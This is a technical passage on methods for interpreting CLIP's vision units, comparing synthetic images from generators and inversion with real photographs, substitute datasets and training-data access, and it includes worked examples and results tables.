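The embedding T(p) is used both to generate the picture and to score it, so a high score may only mean that the picture matches CLIP's encoding of the prompt. If an association in T leads the generator to draw a woman for "a nurse", the score isn't independent evidence that the image encoder also links nurses with women.

Circularity can also hide a concept. CLIP's text embeddings hardly change when the words of a sentence are reordered, so a generator that relies on them may draw the same scene for "a dog chasing a kitten" and "a kitten chasing a dog". The researcher then can't use those pictures to test whether the image encoder can tell the two scenes apart.

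A generator with a different text encoder can still be linked to CLIP through its training data. One trained on LAION-5B, for example, has learned from pictures that CLIP scored as good matches for their captions. People can also sort the finished pictures by what they show, without seeing the prompts. The researcher can then compare CLIP's responses to pictures of men and women in similar uniforms, whatever prompts produced them.

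CLIP can also respond to whether an image is generated, whichever text encoder the generator uses. Asperti found this for paintings, and Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026) studied it for photographs in *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*. They used Imagen 3, two Flux models and Stable Diffusion 3 to make counterparts of real photographs from written descriptions, which kept the subjects similar. They trained linear detectors on CLIP's image features without changing CLIP.

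The measure was mean average precision, which equals 1 if a detector ranks every generated image above every photograph. The detectors reached 0.92 on the matched images, and 0.96 on an older benchmark made mostly with generative adversarial networks (GANs), an earlier type of generator. In both cases, the detectors were trained and tested on the same collection. Detectors trained on images from a different family of generators scored only 0.42 on the GAN benchmark. About half of that benchmark's images are synthetic, so this is no better than guessing.

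CLIP's features therefore contain plenty of information about whether an image is generated, but the useful cues differ between families of generators. Willi and colleagues found that images the detectors rated as synthetic tended to be cleaner, more polished and more carefully composed, while photographs tended to show messier conditions. These differences are partly visible, so removing faint digital traces from generated images may not eliminate them.

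If the concept images are generated and the controls are photographs, the concept vector can pick up the look of generated images. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for fog and one for the look of generated images. Generated pictures of fog average (3, 4) and photographs without fog average (0, 0), so subtracting the second average from the first gives the vector (3, 4). Scored by its dot product with this vector, a generated picture of a sunny street at (0, 4) gets 16, while a photograph of fog at (3, 0) gets only 9. If the controls are generated too, and average (0, 4), the vector is (3, 0), so the sunny street scores 0 and the photograph of fog still scores 9.

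### Five checks in order

Suppose a search for a CLIP unit has produced a picture of a foggy road, and the researcher thinks the unit responds to fog. The following checks start with the easiest:

1. **Several seeds.** Repeat the search from different starting noise. This catches details that appeared by accident in one run. If fog turns up in 30% of searches for unrelated units, it would appear in all five of five searches by chance only about 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵). Agreement between seeds can't reveal an error that the method makes every time. It doesn't measure the strength of a preference either, because optimisation amplifies small differences.
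2. **Several generators.** Repeat the search with generators that differ in design, training data and text encoder, and include at least one that doesn't use CLIP. This catches content that a particular generator adds. If one draws foggy roads and another draws foggy harbours, the road probably came from the generator. With pixel optimisation, the equivalent is to change the image prior. Generators trained on similar pictures may still share a bias.
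3. **A randomised model.** Replace the target model's learned weights with random numbers and run the same search with the same settings. A foggy road that still appears must have come from the generator, the starting prompt or another part of the method. For prompt inversion, randomise only the image encoder, since the text encoder supplies the target. Adebayo and colleagues used this kind of test in 2018 on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a model's output. It won't catch an optimised image that depends on the learned weights but activates the unit by an unusual route.
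4. **A planted concept.** Train a copy of the model to associate a known trigger with a known response, then see whether people who don't know the trigger can identify it from the synthetic images. This catches a method that misses things the model has learned. The trigger should resemble the kind of concept under study. Fog affects the whole image, so a planted haze would be a better test than a small sticker.
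5. **Held-out photographs.** Collect photographs of similar scenes with and without fog that played no part in the search or in naming the unit, and compare the unit's activations. This catches both an unusual route and a response to the look of generated images, because either could make the unit respond to synthetic fog but not to photographed fog. If the difference exists in photographs but is smaller, as Li and colleagues found for teachers in classrooms, the photographs give the better estimate of its size.

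## What each degree of access to real images adds

Held-out photographs can confirm that a CLIP unit responds to fog, but only if the researcher has photographs of fog. Which real images are available therefore limits what a study can claim. For a fog unit, the claims might be:

- **response:** the unit responds to fog
- **typical cases:** most images that trigger the unit show fog, and some show smoke
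- **frequency:** one training image in 2,000 triggers the unit
- **origin:** the unit learned fog from captioned weather photographs

| Real images available | Response | Typical cases | Frequency | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none, only the model's weights | yes, with checks | no | no | no |
| feature statistics from some images | yes, with checks | only for the chosen images | no | no |
| a substitute dataset | yes, for concepts it contains | within that dataset | within that dataset | no |
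| the training data of a similar model | yes, if the target model responds to the same images | within that data | within that data | for the similar model; a hypothesis for the target |
| the full training set | yes | yes | yes | partly; retraining gives stronger evidence |

### Weights only

With nothing but the weights, a researcher can generate images or read concepts from the weights directly. Gentile and colleagues, who did the latter for CLIP's attention heads, used singular value decomposition to split the effect of a head's weight matrix W into separate parts:

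x W = Σ_i σ_i (x · u_i) v_i

Here x is the head's input from one part of the image. The head writes the direction v_i to its output in proportion to how strongly x contains the direction u_i, scaled by σ_i. The analysis covered the last four layers of an open CLIP model, which have 16 heads each and 64 directions per head, or 4,096 directions in total. The largest parts of one direction were "pink red", "red telephone" and "red and white factors".

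A head with a large σ_i can pass on the corresponding concept strongly, but may rarely do so. Suppose σ₁ is 5 and x · u₁ is usually 0.1, while σ₂ is 1 and x · u₂ is usually 2. The first direction then usually contributes 0.5 and the second 2, although the first looks more important from the weights alone. The usual size of x · u_i and the head's attention to each part of an image both depend on which images the model is given.

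The naming procedure may also make a direction look simpler than it is. It picks five phrases one at a time, and after the first it favours phrases similar to those already picked. This makes the descriptions easier to read, but if a direction represented both fog and accordions, the procedure might leave out accordions.

### Feature statistics from some real images

Some models' weights already contain statistics about their training images. Many convolutional networks use batch normalisation, which stores a running mean and variance for each channel during training. DeepInversion, one of the methods in VITAL's user studies, penalises a generated image if its statistics differ from the stored ones. Kazemi and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for vision transformers, which have no batch normalisation, so they couldn't use it on the CLIP model they mainly inverted.

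The stored figures are also averages over every kind of training image, and channels with different patterns of activation can have the same mean and variance. A channel that is at 0 in half of all positions and at 2 in the other half has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. So does a channel that is at 0.5 in 80% of positions and at 3 in the other 20%, which is closer to what a single object against a plain background might produce. Görgün and colleagues found that real activations don't consistently follow a standard distribution such as the bell curve, so VITAL compares complete sorted lists of activations instead of means and variances.

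A developer could in principle publish such lists for a closed model without publishing any images. Outsiders could then generate images with a typical mix of features rather than the most extreme ones. But they would depend on the developer's choice of images, and they still couldn't estimate how often a concept appears in the training data, because fifty photographs of fog give the same lists whether fog appears in one training image in 100 or one in a million.

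### Substitute datasets

A collection of real photographs makes it possible to name thousands of units quickly. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 classifier in under four minutes. Their method has three steps:

1. CLIP scores how well each photograph in the collection fits each name on a list.
2. The target model processes the same photographs, and the program records the unit's activation on each one.
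3. The program picks the name that best fits the photographs with the highest activations.

A simple version of the score for a name t is

score(t) = log p(t | B) − λ log p(t)

B is the set of top-activating photographs, and p(t | B) is CLIP's estimate of the probability that the name fits all of them. The second term penalises names that also fit the photographs for many other units. The final version uses the 100 most activating photographs and gives slightly less weight to lower-ranked ones.

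Oikarinen and Weng tested the method on the classifier's 1,000 output units, where the correct answer for each unit is its class name. The candidates were ImageNet's 1,000 class names.

| Photographs | Units named correctly |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures of 100 kinds of object) | 46.2% |
| Broden (pictures labelled with objects, parts, textures and colours) | 70.5% |
| ImageNet's validation set | 95.0% |
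| ImageNet's validation set and Broden | 95.4% |

The units and the naming method stayed the same, so the difference between 46% and 95% came from the photographs alone. Adding Broden to ImageNet didn't lower accuracy, which suggests that researchers who don't know which collection suits their model can combine several. The scoring rule matters at least as much, since the method named only 15.9% of the units correctly from the ImageNet photographs when it used plain cosine similarity.

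A collection of real images can sometimes help to name a concept that it doesn't contain. CIFAR-100 has no pictures of dogs or birds, but the method used it to find the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the right species for 22 of 59 bird units. It identified two heron units from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. A person looking at those pictures would probably have suggested something else, but the method had the advantage of choosing from a list that included the right name. Even so, it failed for most of the dog and bird units.

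The same unit can also get different names from different image collections. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) named 123 neurons in a place classifier using each of two labelled image sets, ADE20k and Pascal, and 60 of them got very different names. One was named "pool-table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The name from one dataset usually scored too low on the other to count as a match, so most of these neurons probably don't just respond to both concepts.

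They also built concept vectors for 32 concepts from each dataset. Most of the vectors recognised their concept well within their own dataset, yet the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for a concept was below 0.1. Real photographs evidently don't guarantee a stable concept vector. Against this result, the average similarities of 0.54 to 0.59 between vectors from generated images and from photographs look better, although the figures aren't directly comparable because the target models differed and the vectors in the later study shared their negative examples.

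Ramaswamy and colleagues sensibly recommend using images similar to the target model's training data, but outsiders know only roughly what CLIP's training data looked like. The choice of images matters most when estimating how often a unit responds. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. A unit that responded to 90% of dog pictures and nothing else would respond to 10.8% of the images in Pascal and 0.45% in ADE20k, a 24-fold difference.

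If the mix of subjects in the training data were known, a researcher could correct for this:

P_train(trigger) = Σ_c P(trigger | c) × P_train(c)

Here c runs over separate subjects, such as dogs, cars and landscapes. We can estimate P(trigger | c), the share of pictures of each subject that trigger the unit, from a substitute dataset if its pictures of each subject resemble those in the training data. But P_train(c), the share of training images that show each subject, isn't public for CLIP.

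#### What ImageNet reveals about CLIP

Despite these problems, researchers have learned a good deal about CLIP from substitute datasets. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 30,000 features on CLIP's embeddings of ImageNet photographs. They kept the 17,455 features that were active on at least 20 images. With so few examples of the other 12,545, it's hard to tell whether they are useless by-products of training or represent concepts that are rare in ImageNet.

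Some features didn't fit any name on a long list of ImageNet categories. These features responded to clip art, scenes from computer games, US states and pairs of similar-looking objects. An image collection can therefore reveal concepts its makers never labelled, as long as the images contain them.

To find out which features affect CLIP's answers, Dreyer and colleagues estimated how much the similarity y between an image and a text would fall if they switched off feature j:

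R_j ≈ a_j × ∂y/∂a_j

A feature's estimated contribution is its activation a_j multiplied by the gradient of the similarity. For example, a fog feature with an activation of 4 and a gradient of 0.01 would have an estimated contribution of 0.04. When the researchers switched features off in order of their estimated contributions, CLIP's scores fell faster than with any of the five other orderings they tried.

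They then looked for features that contributed far more to an image's score than was normal for its class, inspected these cases by hand, and found over 220 failures. These involved words with two meanings, such as "crane", compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat", writing in the image, or misleading visual associations. Inverting the prompt "crane" might not have revealed the ambiguity, because optimisation tends to return whichever meaning scores highest.

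Features learned from one image collection can also work on another. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, trained their autoencoder on CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, and tested it on ImageNet. The reconstructed embeddings had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 to the originals. However, the researchers verified names for only a little over 120 concepts, although their autoencoders had thousands of features. A substitute dataset may need to be much better for naming the concepts in CLIP's embeddings than for reconstructing the embeddings.

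### A similar model trained on public data

Researchers can investigate where a behaviour came from by using the OpenCLIP models, whose training data is public. They can look for the same behaviour in OpenAI's CLIP and an OpenCLIP model, then search the OpenCLIP model's training data for a likely cause. Kazemi and colleagues took the first step for the sexually explicit images that appeared when they inverted celebrities' names. They inverted nine names 100 times each on three CLIP models with the same type of image encoder, then counted the images that Stable Diffusion's safety checker flagged as explicit.

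| Training data | Flagged, five women's names | Flagged, four men's names | Flagged, all nine names |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's closed dataset | 331 of 500 | 56 of 400 | 387 of 900 (43%) |
| LAION-2B | 86 of 500 | 42 of 400 | 128 of 900 (14%) |
| LAION-400M | 184 of 500 | 44 of 400 | 228 of 900 (25%) |

Nearly all the difference between the models comes from the women's names. Kazemi and colleagues infer that OpenAI didn't curate its dataset carefully and that the dataset probably contains a considerable amount of explicit material.

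Some evidence supports this inference. Earlier work found explicit images in LAION-400M, so at least one model that produces such pictures was trained on such material. The text encoder of OpenAI's CLIP also places one of the women's names close to many explicit words, a result that doesn't depend on the safety checker. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, 2025) compared 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. Among the training factors, the choice of dataset was the strongest predictor of social bias, and differences in architecture had little effect. The paper measured bias in embeddings, not inverted images, but its result makes training data a plausible cause of the differences between the three models.

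The comparison is much weaker evidence of how much explicit material OpenAI's dataset contained. Nine names are a small sample, and the counts vary widely between them. OpenAI's model had the highest count for six names and tied for the highest on a seventh. On average it produced 17.7 more flagged images per name than the LAION-400M model, but the standard error is about 11, so this difference could easily be due to chance. The difference from the LAION-2B model is clearer, at 28.8 images with a standard error of about 11.

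There was also only one model for each dataset, and the models may differ in training length or other settings that affect inversion. Even between the two LAION models, fewer flagged images may not mean cleaner data. The model trained on the larger dataset produced fewer flagged images, yet Kazemi and colleagues cite a finding that hateful content increased by 12% as LAION's datasets grew. Hateful content isn't the same as explicit pictures, but the finding gives no reason to assume that the larger dataset was cleaner.

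The safety checker makes errors too. Let e be the share of a model's images that really are explicit, h the share of explicit images that the checker catches, and m the share of harmless images that it flags by mistake. Then

flagged share = e × h + (1 − e) × m

Suppose half the images from each of OpenAI's model and the LAION-400M model were explicit, and the checker never flagged a harmless one. If it caught 86% of the explicit images from OpenAI's model but only 51% of those from the LAION-400M model, perhaps because they were less clear, it would flag 43% of all images from the first and about 25% from the second. Those are the observed figures, even though both models in this example produce explicit images equally often. People could label a random sample of images from each model to find out whether the checker misses more explicit images from one than from the other.

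The counts are therefore reasonable evidence that OpenAI's data linked some women's names with explicit material, especially when considered with the CLIP neuron that matched pornographic phrases. They don't establish that OpenAI's dataset contained more explicit material than LAION-400M. To estimate how much it contained, a researcher could train several models of the same design on parts of LAION with known shares of explicit images, and check whether the flagged counts rise with those shares. If they do, the researcher would at least have a scale for interpreting the count from OpenAI's model.

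Ghate's result is also a reason for caution, because if the dataset matters most, a model trained on LAION may differ from OpenAI's CLIP in exactly the concepts that depend on the data.

### The full training set

Researchers who have the full training set can count what is in it instead of guessing. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes automatic labels for the people in the entire dataset, including their location in the image and their perceived gender and ethnicity. The labels showed that men, and people perceived as Black or Middle Eastern, were linked with crime-related content more strongly than expected.

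The researchers then compared these counts with the behaviour of CLIP and Stable Diffusion models trained on LAION-400M. They used a straight-line fit:

predicted bias in the model = α + β × (how strongly gender and category go together in the data)

The fit predicted 60% to 70% of the models' gender bias. A researcher studying a CLIP model trained on this dataset could therefore count the men in images whose captions mention students, and inverted images can't replace that count.

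Even this doesn't prove where an association came from. The fit leaves 30% to 40% of the bias unexplained, and the labels come from classifiers that can be wrong. Two patterns may also occur together in the data without one causing the model's behaviour. A stronger test would be to change the suspected images, retrain the model and check whether the association disappears. Casper and colleagues did the reverse by planting associations in an image classifier, but retraining a model as large as CLIP for each question would be very expensive.

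Synthetic images are still needed with full access to the training data, since ranking the training images can't separate things that always appear together in them, such as birds and branches.

### DEXTER and methods that use real images

Each level of access to real images adds something, so one would expect methods that use none to do worse. Carnemolla and colleagues directly compared DEXTER with methods that use data twice, both times on image classifiers.

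DEXTER trained two classifiers to tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties. One learned from a balanced set of faces, the other from a set with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. DEXTER's report on each age group summarised captions of 50 generated pictures. DEXTER also used the same procedure to write reports from the real training images. The similarity between the two kinds of report ranged from 0.85 to 0.92, with a mean of 0.90.

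The score of 0.90 has no baseline. The same language model wrote both reports with the same instructions, and both were about faces, so they would have been fairly similar whatever the pictures showed. Comparing a report on the biased classifier with one on the balanced classifier would show how much of the 0.90 comes from the format.

The report on the balanced classifier's younger group found no significant bias, as hoped. The report on the biased classifier mentioned that men were overrepresented, but only as a "slight focus" and after longer remarks about skin tone and facial features. Gender was the only imbalance the researchers had introduced on purpose, but a reader who didn't know that would have had trouble picking it out.

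The other comparison tested whether DEXTER's words could help to correct a biased classifier. On CelebA, a collection of over 200,000 photographs of faces, the task was to recognise blonde hair, and few of the blonde people were men. On Waterbirds, the task was to tell water birds from land birds, with some birds shown against the wrong background. The procedure was as follows:

1. DEXTER finds four words that activate a class. For blonde hair they were "woman", "person", "head" and "girl".
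2. CLIP compares the words with the images in the dataset, and the program uses the results and the class labels to divide the images into groups.
3. A new classifier trains on these images with a method called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which reduces the error of the worst group instead of the average error.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. B2T takes its words from captions of images the classifier got wrong. LADDER uses a language model to suggest biases from images the classifier is unsure about.

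| Method | CelebA: worst group | CelebA: average | Waterbirds: worst group | Waterbirds: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 47.7 | 94.9 | 62.6 | 97.3 |
| DRO with the true groups | 90.0 | 93.3 | 89.9 | 91.5 |
| DRO with B2T's words | 90.4 | 93.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| LADDER | 89.2 | 89.8 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| DRO with DEXTER's words | 91.3 | 91.7 | 90.5 | 92.0 |

DEXTER had the highest accuracy for the worst group on CelebA, but its lead over B2T was 0.9 points, equal to B2T's reported margin of error. Its average accuracy was 1.5 points lower. LADDER did better on Waterbirds. Overall, DEXTER's words seem to have been about as useful as words from real images.

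That is still a good result for a method that finds its words without seeing the dataset. The paper's table marks DEXTER as using no data, but this is true only of the first step. The second and third steps used the dataset's images and labels, so someone without real images couldn't achieve the 91.3%.

### Combining photographs and synthetic images

Access to more photographs doesn't make a model harder to interpret, because researchers can still generate synthetic images. People find photographs easier to read, but ranking them doesn't show which concepts the collection lacks. Synthetic images can show those concepts, so researchers who stop at the photographs may miss them.

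One way to combine the two is to rank the photographs and search for synthetic images separately, so that neither result influences the other, and then compare them:

| Photographs show | Synthetic images show | Possible explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| fog | fog | the unit responds to fog | test other concepts that look similar, such as smoke |
| fog | accordions | the collection lacks accordions, or the search found an unusual route through the network | find photographs of accordions and measure the activation |
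| fog | nothing recognisable | the image prior doesn't suit the unit | try a different prior, and rely on the photographs for now |
| nothing in common | fog | the collection lacks fog, or the generator added it | find photographs of fog and repeat the search with another generator |

When the results disagree, the researcher can use the synthetic image to decide which photographs to look for. The researcher can search a much larger public collection, as in DASH, or take new photographs. If the synthetic image shows an accordion, for example, and photographs of accordions also activate the unit strongly, then the original collection didn't reveal everything the unit responds to. If the photographs don't activate the unit strongly, the synthetic image was probably misleading.

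Labeling a random sample of all the photographs above the activation threshold describes typical cases better than looking at the top nine. Suppose 10,000 photographs out of a million trigger the unit, and a random sample of 200 of these contains 120 with fog, 50 with smoke and 30 with other things. Then about 60% of the photographs that trigger the unit show fog, with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, even though the top nine might all show fog. The unit responds to 1% of this collection, and a report should name the collection next to that figure because the share in CLIP's training data may be very different.

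Edited photographs can then show whether the concept itself causes the response. Dreyer and colleagues tested a classifier that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, from the embeddings of a medical version of CLIP. Real photographs had suggested that the classifier treated a red tint as a sign of a harmless spot. When they added red to the test images, the classifier's accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while its accuracy on other spots rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. They then trained a new classifier on embeddings to which they had added random amounts of the red-tint feature, so that the tint was no longer a useful clue. The same edit reduced this classifier's accuracy on melanomas by only about 5 percentage points.
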